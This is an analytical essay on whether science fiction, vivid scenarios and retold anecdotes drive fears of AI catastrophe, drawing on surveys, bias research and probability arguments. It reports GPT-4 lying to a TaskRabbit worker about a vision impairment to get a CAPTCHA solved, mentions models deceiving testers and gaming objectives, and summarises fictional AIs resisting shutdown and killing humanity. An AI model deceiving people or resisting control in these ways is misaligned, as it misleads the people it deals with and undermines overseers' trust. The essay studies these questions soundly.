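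The charge is most persuasive as a claim about selection. Writers and studios need plots that hold an audience, and a machine that simply does its job doesn't provide one. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* observes that a scary story draws a larger audience than a happy one. So the stories that reach the public will mostly be ones in which AI goes wrong, whatever AI is really like. Robots rose against their makers in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which Howard's *Apocalyptomania* dates to 1921. HAL followed in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, then Skynet in *The Terminator* and the machines of *The Matrix*. After a century of such stories, revolt feels like the natural course for a capable machine. Someone who has absorbed the pattern feels dread when a chatbot does something clever, and would feel it even if AI were harmless, because the studios would have made the same films.

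### Plot devices in forecasts

The journalist Timothy B. Lee looks for Hollywood's influence in the forecasts themselves. In Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, he begins with the film *The Imitation Game*, in which the codebreaker Alan Turing has a decisive idea in a bar, runs back to his machine and breaks the German codes within minutes, helped by a team of about six. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park and refined their methods over months. Lee finds four similar simplifications in forecasts of AI catastrophe.

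| Plot device | In films | In forecasts | Lee's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moment that changes everything | Neo takes the red pill in *The Matrix* | A system reaches human-level ability and rapidly improves itself into a superintelligence | AI already helps to build its successors, and each generation makes the next a little easier |
| One being with unique powers | There is only one Spider-Man | The first superintelligent system takes over the world | Companies run many copies of a model, so people would have powerful AI to defend them |
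| Machines that are like people | HAL, C-3PO | AI systems become ambitious and outcompete humans | Useful systems need freedom over small decisions, while people can keep the large ones |
| The misunderstood genius | Turing battles sceptics who can't see the point of his machine | An AI's advice is too advanced for people to judge, so they have to defer to it | Real geniuses can usually explain themselves, as Turing did |

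Lee finds it silly to dismiss a forecast as science fiction, since talking computers and self-driving cars were science fiction a generation ago. His objections are about how companies build and sell AI, and some are now out of date. In 2024 he wrote that every powerful system he could think of lacked the capacity for longer-term planning, but companies have since released agents that work through long tasks on their own.

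The resemblance to films is weak evidence about what caused the forecasts. Lee takes his example of a sudden turning point from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it comes with an argument about self-improving systems. The argument may be wrong, but a critic who says it came from films needs more evidence than a resemblance. Forecasts and films both leave out most of what happens in the world, as any description of the future in a few pages must.

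### A warning from an alarmed author

The best-known argument against drawing conclusions from science fiction comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the view that advanced AI threatens human survival. He first used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, and published *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* in 2007. He was tired of hearing "Oh, you mean like the Terminator movies" whenever he brought up advanced AI.

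He argues in part that a story can't express uncertainty. A forecaster can give one outcome 30% and another 20%, but a novelist has to choose one particular weapon for the hero. Each detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, and a short label such as "the *Matrix* scenario" hides how many details there are.

He also objects to taking a scenario from a film and asking whether it will happen. Suppose a scenario is so specific that it is one of 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely possibilities. Each bit of evidence halves the number that remain, so it takes 98 bits to get down to four candidates and only two more to settle on one. Nearly all the evidence is needed to find the candidates. Someone who begins with "Will AIs put us in capsules, yes or no?" is considering a candidate that a scriptwriter chose without that evidence.

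Yudkowsky complains that viewers treat films as precedents, even though they rarely believe that films are prophecies. They mention that building a very smart AI led to nuclear war in *The Terminator* as if they were citing a historical event, such as the fall of an Italian city-state in the fourteenth century. He admits doing this himself. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain-computer interfaces, Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then noticed that he was arguing about a fictional person.

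He could have written the essay and still had the bias it warns against, and he had clearly read a lot of science fiction. But the essay does help show which beliefs the argument weakens. The argument counts heavily against a detailed scenario taken from a film, such as a robot army marching on the cities. It has much less force against the broad claim that people might permanently lose control of advanced AI, because that claim covers many scenarios and so needs far less evidence to be worth considering.

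The argument also applies to calm about AI. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's question about when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct, with no warning and no other civilisation to replace it. Such a film would be dull, because drama needs a contest, preferably one that human heroes can win. Someone who has watched dozens of films in which survivors defeat the machines may come to feel that people always find a way to survive, and that feeling would be no better grounded than the dread.

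### Does fiction change what people think?

Most people in rich countries have seen some of these films. In a 2016 CBS News survey cited in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), only 19% of respondents had not seen any of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Such wide exposure makes the causal premise plausible but doesn't establish it.

Researchers have used autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, to test whether science fiction is a source of alarm. In a passage that ICDS (2018) quotes, Paul Scharre, who has written a book about these weapons, wondered whether anyone would fear them if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested a version of his question on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, in an experiment published in 2018 that they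 summarise for Good Authority. They gave everyone a list of popular science-fiction films and series and asked which they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them.

Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference across the sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened the opposition of the most devoted fans. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons. Carpenter had earlier found that support for a campaign to ban the weapons was the same whether or not its name included "killer robots", and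 concluded that campaigners were drawing on existing public concern rather than creating it.

The result for fans could mean that films made them hostile to the weapons, or that people with certain attitudes watch more science fiction. The effect of the reminder is better evidence of influence, because the experiment varied the order of the questions, but it appeared only in a small subgroup, where chance findings are common. The lack of an effect in everyone else is also limited evidence, because a reminder at the start of a survey only tests whether thinking about films changes an opinion within minutes. It can't detect an attitude that films instilled over thirty years, which would be present in both halves of the sample.

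A study that followed people over time comes a little closer to answering the question. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They asked how often people watched science fiction, and measured support for AI on a five-point scale using questions about developing, funding and banning it.

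When asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 11% of respondents mentioned science fiction and 13% described the technology as frightening, out of control or harmful, with some overlap between the two groups. Only 56 people, about 3% of the sample, mentioned the end of the world or a takeover. Frequent viewers were more likely to mention science fiction, but no more likely to describe AI as out of control. People who mentioned science fiction were also no less supportive of AI than others, after the researchers controlled for other characteristics.

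How often people watched science fiction also did not predict how their support changed between the two interviews. Each step up in viewing had an estimated effect of 0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.03. Three steps separate people who rarely watch science fiction from those who watch it nearly every day, so the data are compatible with a difference between these groups anywhere from about 0.1 points against AI to about 0.2 points in its favour. Technology news was mostly favourable at the time, and people who followed it nearly every day moved about 0.3 points towards AI relative to those who seldom did.

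Brewer and colleagues did find that heavier science fiction viewing went with a shift against AI among people who often discussed technology with friends and family, and with a shift in favour among those who followed technology news closely. Accounting for these differences between groups explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in people's later attitudes. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment in which people saw different texts and pictures. Support for AI was lowest among those who read about its dangers alongside menacing images such as Skynet, and highest among those who read about its benefits alongside friendly robots. Fictional images can therefore help to shift opinion briefly when the accompanying text supports the same view.

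Some studies have even linked watching robot films to less fear of robots. In the preliminary findings of *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, people who had seen more robot films had more positive attitudes to robots, and the link was clearest for *Wall-E*, *Moon* and *Bicentennial Man*. Green's *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds* describes a study of 379 Americans aged 60 to 86 that suggested something similar. These are correlations, and people who already like robots may choose to see films about them. But the same doubt about causation applies to the hostility of the science-fiction fans in Young and Carpenter's sample.

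None of these studies measured anyone's p(doom). People can support a ban on a weapon, or oppose public funding for research, without expecting extinction. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) deals more directly with expectations. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, none of them studying science or technology. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student thought would actually happen.

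In answering the first question, 50 of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being prompted, including seven of the eight who said it had no influence on them. One student remarked, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." But most thought the films exaggerated a real problem, and they tended to place the worst outcomes one or two centuries away. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six dismissed it entirely. Students in the second group, many of whom had used ChatGPT, relied less on films and more on their own experience.

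The interviews suggest that films give people a picture of AI catastrophe without convincing many of them that it is likely. Vicsek and Pinter also report that a few students found the films so negative that they became more positive about AI in response, and suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble a film plot. Interviews with sixty students can't show how common either reaction is, but someone trying to debunk calm about AI could use these reactions in the same way that critics of alarm use *The Terminator*.

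The causal premise also requires that nothing better than fiction produced the alarm, and arguments about AI are at least one rival cause. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at Harvard that heard a talk on existential risk from AI, followed by a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the risk from advanced AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%, and those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. People who attend such events are hardly typical, a survey taken as they leave may catch a passing mood, and the arguments they heard may have been bad. But no film caused the change that evening, and a critic would have to examine the arguments to find out whether the change was connected with the truth.

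### Countries with different stories

If nearly everyone in a country has seen the same films, comparing its citizens may not show the films' effect, but comparing countries could. In Asia Times, the journalist Jan Krikke argues that the Western fear of runaway AI owes much to *WarGames* (1983) and *The Terminator* (1984), whereas people in Asia usually regard the technology as a tool. If he is right, publics raised on stories of machine revolt should be more worried than other publics.

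Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, asked about 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States which stories about AI in war had most influenced their thinking. In France, India and the United States, the story in which machines overthrow their creators came second, behind one in which AI makes better weapons. In Japan its influence was modest, and 34% of respondents said that none of the four stories in the survey had influenced them. Yet in a 2020 Ipsos poll, about 59% of Japanese respondents opposed autonomous weapons, compared with 55% of Americans.

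India differs from Krikke's prediction in the opposite way. More than a quarter of Indian respondents named works of popular culture, mostly films, and the most frequently named, such as *Robot* and *Ra.One*, have plots that resemble the Western stories of revolt. Fifty-seven percent said that popular culture had influenced their views on regulating autonomous weapons. But India was the only country in the Ipsos survey where a majority (56%) supported such weapons.

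In these two countries, then, opposition to the weapons doesn't track the influence of science fiction. Japanese respondents gave other reasons, including pacifism and the country's post-war constitution, and some Indians thought AI would help their army protect people. The comparison is rough, because it sets one survey beside another from two years earlier, concerns weapons rather than extinction, and relies on people knowing what has influenced them. Bode and colleagues say they were not trying to establish causes.

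Wealth may explain more of the pattern than fiction does. Each month Morning Consult asks people in 19 countries how much of a threat AI poses to their country, and it finds high concern in many rich countries and lower concern in many developing ones. Rich and poor countries differ in their labour markets and hopes for economic growth as well as in their films. To show that the films matter, a critic would need to compare countries with similar labour markets and hopes for growth whose people grew up with different stories.

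### Who had the idea first

The worry is older than cinema. In an 1863 article, the English writer Samuel Butler argued that people were creating their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves and act on their own. "In the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race", he wrote, in a passage that Musa Giuliano quotes. Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, though how serious he was is hard to tell. He later used the idea in his novel *Erewhon*.

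George Eliot imagined machines supplanting humans in 1879, in a chapter reproduced in *AI Doomerism in 1879*. Her narrator has watched a machine at the Bank of England weigh gold coins and reject the light ones, and wonders where such inventions will lead. His friend Trost assures him that machines are "the slaves of our race" and will always need people to build, feed and read them. The narrator replies that, by Trost's own account, better machines need less tending. He argues that if they eventually supply, repair and reproduce themselves, natural selection will favour them over us. Eliot's machines have no feelings and bear no malice, and one discharges a current into another "entirely without animosity".

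Computer scientists took up the subject about seventy years later. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would probably soon surpass human abilities, and that people should at some stage expect them to take control, as in *Erewhon*. His wartime colleague I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that rapid growth in machine intelligence might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. In the 1960s, Good developed the idea that a machine better than people at designing machines would cause an "intelligence explosion". Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1964 that learning machines would carry out instructions too literally.

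Science fiction clearly influenced some of these people. Turing cited a novel, and Wiener drew on "The Monkey's Paw" and the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that the genre has encouraged generations of engineers to accept its favourite ideas regardless of their merits. But Grba counts hopeful ideas among these, such as a benevolent merger of human and machine intelligence. A critic who uses the influence of fiction to debunk predictions of disaster must also debunk promises of immortality on the same grounds.

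Researchers also influenced fiction. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so someone who fears AI because of HAL may have got a little of that fear from a mathematician who had thought about the danger. The golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend that runs out of control, may also have changed in response to science. Musa Giuliano cites the scholar Brian Lancaster, who holds that the golem of the early versions was neither a servant nor dangerous, and that storytellers added both traits as attitudes to science shifted.

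The simplest explanation is that Butler and Eliot reasoned from what they could see. Machines were improving quickly, and Darwin had recently explained how one kind of creature displaces another. They could connect the two without a film to suggest it. *Frankenstein* was already famous, so both writers had some exposure to fiction about created beings, but its creature is made of flesh and driven by misery, and it plays no part in Eliot's argument.

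A commenter on the Eliot chapter uses its early date to argue against alarm. If someone could foresee the danger in 1879, he says, then modern belief in it can't depend much on the technical details of modern AI, and probably comes from something more like a philosophical attitude. Another commenter replies that Leonardo da Vinci believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics, and that this didn't make the Wright brothers' confidence in their aeroplane baseless. He adds that Victorians also had intuitions about why machines were safe. He doesn't quote Trost, but Trost's remark about slaves is one example, and it closely resembles what many people who aren't alarmed about AI say today.

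The first participant then makes a narrower point, which seems right. Eliot's narrator asks how anyone can know that machines will *not* come to sustain themselves. That question is enough to show that the danger is possible, but not that it is probable. Anyone who thinks it probable needs a further reason, and if their only reason is that it feels probable, the early history doesn't support that feeling.

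### What the storyteller knew

The epistemic premise is that fiction has no connection with the truth about AI. This is true of some stories, whose writers made things up just as Nysha's author made up the butterflies of Namibia. A studio that wants a villain will make a film about a murderous computer whether or not real computers are dangerous. If such films are equally probable whether or not AI is dangerous, their likelihood ratio is 1, and they provide no evidence of danger, however many someone has watched.

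Other stories contain some reasoning about real mechanisms, often mixed with invention. In "The Monkey's Paw", a magic charm grants a man's wish for £200 through his son's death. Wiener saw that the danger lay in getting what you ask for instead of what you intend, and argued that learning machines would pose the same danger. A machine set to win a game will try to win as the rules define winning, even if its owner intended something else. Wiener used the story to illustrate his argument, which he based on how such machines work.

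The same distinction applies to the two films Krikke discusses. He describes the computer in *WarGames* as pursuing its programmed objective literally, and Skynet as waking up, forming intentions and rebelling. He offers both as sources of an unreasonable fear. But he also writes that today's models sometimes appear to deceive the people testing them, and explains this as a system finding unexpected ways to score well on the objective its designers set. By his account, then, something like the mechanism in *WarGames* exists, though he describes nothing in today's models that resembles Skynet's awakening.

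Someone who suspects that films are behind her alarm could therefore try imagining the future without the elements that only a story needs, such as the AI's hatred, its moment of awakening and the final battle. If that future no longer seems dangerous, films probably caused her alarm. If it still seems likely that a very capable system with a badly chosen goal would resist correction, she is relying on a claim she can examine. The test is imperfect because years of films may have made that claim sound more plausible than it should, so she would still need evidence for it.

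### Harms that appeared first in fiction

Defenders of alarm sometimes reply that many of AI's present harms were once science fiction too. *Current AI harms are also sci-fi* collects examples. In the 1958 story "Thing of Beauty", a man wins an art competition with a machine's drawing. In 2022, an image made with Midjourney won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. In "All the Troubles of the World", also from 1958, a computer predicts crimes and officials detain a man for one he knows nothing about, much as critics of predictive policing fear. A 1953 comic shows robots discriminating against one another by colour.

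These cases refute the argument that an event won't happen because it has happened in a story. But few people argue this crudely, as a commenter on the post points out. On his reading, sceptics mean that there is no clear sign of AI catastrophe outside fiction, and that it would depend on other things that also exist only in fiction. A list of successful predictions barely weakens that argument, because it leaves out science fiction's failures, such as teleportation, antigravity and faster-than-light spacecraft.

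Writers have imagined so many futures that fiction includes almost everything AI will do and much that it never will. A danger's appearance in fiction is therefore almost no evidence for or against it. Useful evidence would have to come from outside fiction, such as a model deceiving its testers, and people can debate how much that shows without mentioning films.

### Stories that machines read

Language models add a complication that Butler and Eliot could not have foreseen. A developer first trains a model to predict the next words in an enormous collection of text, which may include novels, film scripts, arguments about Skynet and essays warning of AI catastrophe, and then trains it further to act as an AI assistant. Suppose the assistant reads a message saying that its operators are about to shut it down. Many stories about AI begin this way, and in many of them the machine fights back.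 If the model has learned to continue such situations as the stories do, fiction would help to cause the behaviour it depicts.

Researchers can test whether stories about treacherous AI affect a model's behavior by training two copies of the model on the same text, adding such stories to only one, and comparing how the two behave. To be convincing, any difference would have to persist through the later training that developers use to make models well behaved. It would also have to appear when the model has real tools and a task to complete, since a model that writes a sinister speech when asked to play a villain may only be writing fiction.

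If the effect is real, fiction is a third factor that explains both the fear and part of the danger. For example, a woman might have seen *The Terminator* as a child in 1984 and dreaded intelligent machines ever since. The film would explain her dread and, through the scripts and discussions in the training data, would also explain why some AI systems behave badly. Her intuition may then seem to have been right all along.

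She is much like Jack, whose implanted belief about the streak in the cloud chamber happened to share a cause with the streak. Her dread is not a response to how developers train AI. She formed it before anyone was training language models on film scripts, and she would feel the same if every developer had removed every robot story from its data. Her dread is therefore not evidence of danger, even after she hears about training data.

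Learning about the effect would, however, give her a new reason for concern, one that applies equally to someone who has never seen the film. The strength of that reason depends on how large the effect is and how easily developers can remove it, for instance by filtering out the stories or adding others in which AI systems behave well. Even a large effect would show only that models sometimes imitate fictional villains. Concluding that humans would permanently lose control would require further argument.

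Critics who say that a fear comes straight out of science fiction normally imply that it has nothing to do with real machines. If the effect is real, they can't assume that about machines trained on science fiction. Reassuring stories could have the same effect. If models learn from Data, the loyal android in *Star Trek*, they may behave better, but a man who trusts AI because he grew up watching Data would have no better grounds for his trust than the woman has for her dread.

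## Vivid scenarios and ease of imagination

Stories can shape opinions about AI even when they are meant as predictions rather than entertainment. Some people who expect an AI catastrophe have described in detail how one might happen, with dates, companies and a named AI. Critics suspect that readers find these scenarios convincing because they are easy to picture.

Suppose a man puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 2%. He reads a scenario in which a company gradually loses control of its system, and afterwards he says 10%. If the scenario showed him a danger he had never considered, he may have been right to raise his estimate. But he may have raised it only because a catastrophe is now easier to imagine, without having learned anything. Psychologists have studied since the 1970s how imagining an event can make it seem more likely, and some of their results have held up better than others.

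### Judging by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. This availability heuristic usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads people when examples are easy to recall for some other reason.

In one experiment, the two psychologists asked 152 people whether the letters K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter. But 105 people chose the first for most of the letters, presumably because it is easier to think of words that begin with K than of words with K in third place, such as "ask". In another experiment, people heard a list of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 who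 then judged which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the one with the more famous names.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judge the likelihood of an event that has never happened by trying to construct a story that leads to it from the present. If they can't think of one, the event seems impossible or very unlikely, and if they think of a compelling one, it seems probable. A compelling story may also make it harder to think of others that end differently. Tversky and Kahneman offer these ideas as speculation and don't test them.

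*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) tested part of the idea. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than the others did, though imagining it had taught them nothing about either candidate. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted. Asking some students to explain the event they imagined made no further difference.

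The letter experiment has replicated well. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, describes a 2016 project that repeated it with about 2,900 people. The average answer was half a standard deviation from neutral, in the wrong direction.

There is much less support for the idea that people judge by ease itself. Someone who finds it easy to think of words beginning with K also thinks of more of them, and may be judging by the number. To separate the two, researchers asked some people for a few examples of their own assertive behaviour and others for many. People who judge by ease should rate themselves as less assertive after struggling to find many examples. Experiments published in 1991 seemed to show this, and hundreds of studies used the same method. But Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reports that the effect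 did not appear in a national sample of 1,323 people or in a preregistered replication. It also analyses 128 published tests, of which 83% were statistically significant, and estimates that the figure would have been about 8% if researchers had published every test they ran.

A critic of AI scenarios therefore shouldn't treat it as settled that events seem likely when they are easy to imagine. Carroll's experiments are more relevant, but they were small, and one of the predictions didn't change. A safer claim is that people give too much weight to the examples they happen to have in mind.

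### How detail makes a story feel likelier

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because whenever the detailed version is true, the original is true too. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often judge the detailed version more probable, and called this error the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is Linda, who studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second description, which fits her better but can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When another group was asked which description they would bet on for a chance to win $10, 56% still chose the second.

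Their experiments on forecasting are closer to the case of AI. In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chances of events in the following year. Some gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Others gave 0.47% to a Russian invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations. In a similar experiment with 245 students, the estimates were 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people and 3.1% for a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

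Tversky and Kahneman think that people confuse how likely an outcome is given a certain cause with how likely the cause and the outcome are together. An invasion of Poland would have made a break in relations quite likely. On their account, forecasters started from that high probability and didn't reduce it enough to allow for how unlikely the invasion was. If this is right, a scenario writer can make an outcome seem more probable by supplying a cause that would probably lead to it, even if the cause is improbable.

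The Linda result has replicated, though a similar one did not. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, asked 1,032 people online to estimate how many of 100 people like Linda fit a description. The average was 10 for bank tellers and 19 for feminist bank tellers. But for James, a college dropout from a bohemian family, people estimated 18 Republicans and 15 who were both Republicans and artists. So the fallacy is real, but it doesn't appear every time an added detail fits the person. The replication used personality sketches, so it doesn't directly test the forecasting results.

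The conjunction rule shows that the two groups in Istanbul gave inconsistent answers, but not which group's estimate was less accurate. Those who read about Poland may have overestimated the probability of the story, or those who considered only the suspension may have underestimated its probability because they couldn't think what would cause it. Similarly, the man who went from 2% to 10% after reading a scenario about AI may have been too swayed by it, or his earlier estimate may have been too low because he hadn't imagined enough.

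### Five steps at 80%

Consider a scenario about AI with five steps:

1. A company builds a system that is better than people at most intellectual work.
2. The system's goals differ from those the company intended.
3. The company's tests fail to reveal this.
4. The system gains control of money and computers that nobody can easily take back.
5. People try to regain control and fail.

Suppose each of the five steps has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have. The chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader may still finish the story feeling that the ending is more likely than any single step, because each event gives her a reason to expect the next and nothing seems far-fetched.

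The condition "if the earlier ones have" is important. If 80% were the chance of each step considered separately, the whole story could have any probability from 0 to 80%, depending on how often the steps occur together. Multiplying the separate probabilities of steps that tend to occur together gives an answer that is too low.

The 33% is also the probability of only one story. A story with twenty steps at 80% each has a probability of about 1%. If there were thirty such stories, no two of which could both come true, the probability that one of them would happen is about 35%. So showing that a particular scenario is very unlikely doesn't show that catastrophe is very unlikely.

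Tversky and Kahneman point out that people tend to underestimate the probability of outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. A developer's plan for keeping a powerful AI system under control could likewise fail in ways that nobody has written a story about. But people could also write thirty stories in which the plan works or nobody needs it. The number of stories on each side mostly reflects how much time people have spent writing them.

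### What the storytellers are claiming

Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible or set bounds on its probability, but can be highly misleading as the main way of estimating that probability. How much an unlikely detail counts against a story depends on which of these uses the author intends.

Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes one ending of "AI 2027", a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In that ending, an AI called Consensus-1 covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker calls the scenario a forecast and quotes the project's statement that 2027 was its "modal (most likely) year at the time of publication". He seems to read 2027 as the predicted year of extinction,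 though the ending he quotes places extinction in 2030.

The most likely year can still be unlikely, just as 1–1 can be the most likely score in a football match that will probably end differently. The authors' median dates were "somewhat longer", so they thought events would more likely than not happen later than in the scenario. One of them, the blogger Scott Alexander, has put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. That estimate covers every route to extinction, so the probability of this exact sequence of factories, weapons and drones must be far lower. A reader who gives the sequence itself a one-in-five chance has made the same mistake as the forecasters did about Poland.

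An advantage of treating the scenario as a forecast is that readers can check its dates. If AI progress in 2027 falls well short of what it describes, they should trust it less about timing. Such a shortfall would give them less reason to change their minds about whether people could control such systems once companies had built them.

One of the three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is entirely a story about a fictional AI called Sable. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain about this, and that nearly every chapter begins with an allegory or is itself fiction. They want evidence from existing systems instead. But they also describe the book's parables as illustrating theoretical arguments, and Sable's story seems to be an illustration too. Soares explained the title to the writer Yascha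 Mounk as the claim that if anyone builds an AI that is better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely outcome is that everyone on the planet dies. This could be true even if nothing like Sable's story ever happens.

If the Sable scenario is an illustration, its improbable details are no objection to the book, but it also adds no support to the argument it illustrates. A reader whose estimate rose from 20% to 60% while reading the book should ask whether the argument alone would have raised it that much.

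Either story could also show that catastrophe is possible. If each step is possible given the ones before it, so is the ending, which is a fair answer to someone who says that software could never kill anybody. One reader who replied to Barnett and colleagues argued similarly that if he can think of a way for an AI to deceive the people training it, a more capable AI might think of one too. Such arguments show only that the probability is above zero. A story can set a higher minimum, because anyone who gives it a 1% chance must give catastrophe at least a 1% chance. But that 1% is a judgment about a vivid story, so it may be too high.

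### Eight ways for the alarm to be wrong

In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, the commentator Richard Hanania argues against alarm on the grounds that long stories are improbable. He says that those who expect catastrophe must be right about everything, while their critics need to be right about only one thing. If there are ten arguments against catastrophe and each has a 20% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%.

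He then lists eight arguments with probabilities that he says he "just made up". They include that AI research will stagnate indefinitely (35%), that making AI do what we want will be fairly easy (30%), that AI will seek power only if someone programs it to (25%) and that AI will simply be benevolent (10%). Together, the eight arguments give an 88% chance that the alarm is mistaken and a 12% chance that humanity ends.

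The calculation assumes that the eight arguments are independent and that any one of them, if correct, would prevent catastrophe. Both assumptions are doubtful. Hanania suggests that the argument about power-seeking may be part of the argument that alignment is easy, and that two of his arguments about the nature of intelligence are similar. He also writes that AI systems might keep one another in check, but that this could create dangers as well as opportunities for humanity. The table shows how his figure changes under other assumptions.

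| Assumption about the eight arguments | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Independent, and each enough on its own (Hanania's) | 12% |
| The same, but counting each overlapping pair once, at its higher figure | 22% |
| Independent, but each prevents catastrophe only half the time | 38% |
| Overlapping as much as the numbers allow | 65% |
| Overlapping as little as the numbers allow | 0% |

The last two rows are extremes that nobody need believe, but they show how much the overall probability depends on how the eight numbers are related. Every row also assumes that catastrophe is certain if all eight arguments fail, which favors the alarmed side. Hanania expects that arguments he hasn't thought of would lower the probability further.

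A reader of Hanania's essay used the same reasoning to argue for the opposite conclusion, since AI could kill us in many ways and only one has to succeed. If there are ten independent ways, each with a 20% chance, the chance of extinction is 89%. Hanania's method gives an 89% chance of survival from ten arguments. These results can't both be right, so at least one of the calculations must use wrong probabilities or treat related items as independent.

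One way to combine the two is to separate the conditions that every route to catastrophe shares from the routes themselves. For example, someone must build a very capable AI, and its goals must conflict with ours. If there are three such conditions, each with a 60% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is about 22%. If those conditions hold and there are ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 65%. The overall chance is then about 14%. These numbers are made up as well, but the structure shows what is right in Hanania's argument. Several of his eight points, such as stagnation in research, would remove a shared condition, and no number of extra routes could make up for that.

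Hanania writes that he instinctively thought the alarmed side was wrong before he had worked out why, and that this could be motivated reasoning. He adds that he could make their case look worse by listing each way of solving the problem separately. But a longer list of the same possibilities adds no new evidence. If it makes him more confident, then detail is strengthening his calm in the same way that it strengthens the alarm he criticises.

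### How an anecdote about GPT-4 grew

People also tell stories about what AI systems have already done. These stories can be good evidence, but they may lose inconvenient details as they spread.

In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told a television audience about a test of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. By his account, the model couldn't solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out robots, so it went to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked a worker to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The journalist Amanda Gefter calls this version "wildly misleading" in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026). The Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, has published its record of what happened in *The TaskRabbit example*.

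| | Harari's version | Gefter's version | Test record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring a person | GPT-4 did it after failing a puzzle | Researchers told it to | The prompt told it to, and supplied a TaskRabbit account |
| Name and money | Not mentioned | Researchers supplied a fake name and a credit card | Researchers supplied a fake name and a debit card with $250 |
| Help during the task | Not mentioned | Researchers dealt with TaskRabbit for it and nudged it when it "forgot what it was doing" | A researcher carried out its browser commands, and replaced one step of its reasoning with a hint to ask the worker again |
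| The lie | GPT-4 told the worker it had a vision impairment | GPT-4 made up a statistically likely excuse | GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse, then did so |
| The result | The worker solved the puzzle | Not mentioned | The worker answered two puzzles, but the second had timed out before GPT-4 could submit his answer |

Gefter notes that Harari's version closely follows the one OpenAI published, which left out the prompts and the researchers' help. The journalist Joseph Cox quotes the last line of OpenAI's version: "The human then provides the results." Without the researchers and the expired puzzle, the story has a single character who forms a plan and succeeds, which makes it easier to remember and more frightening than what happened.

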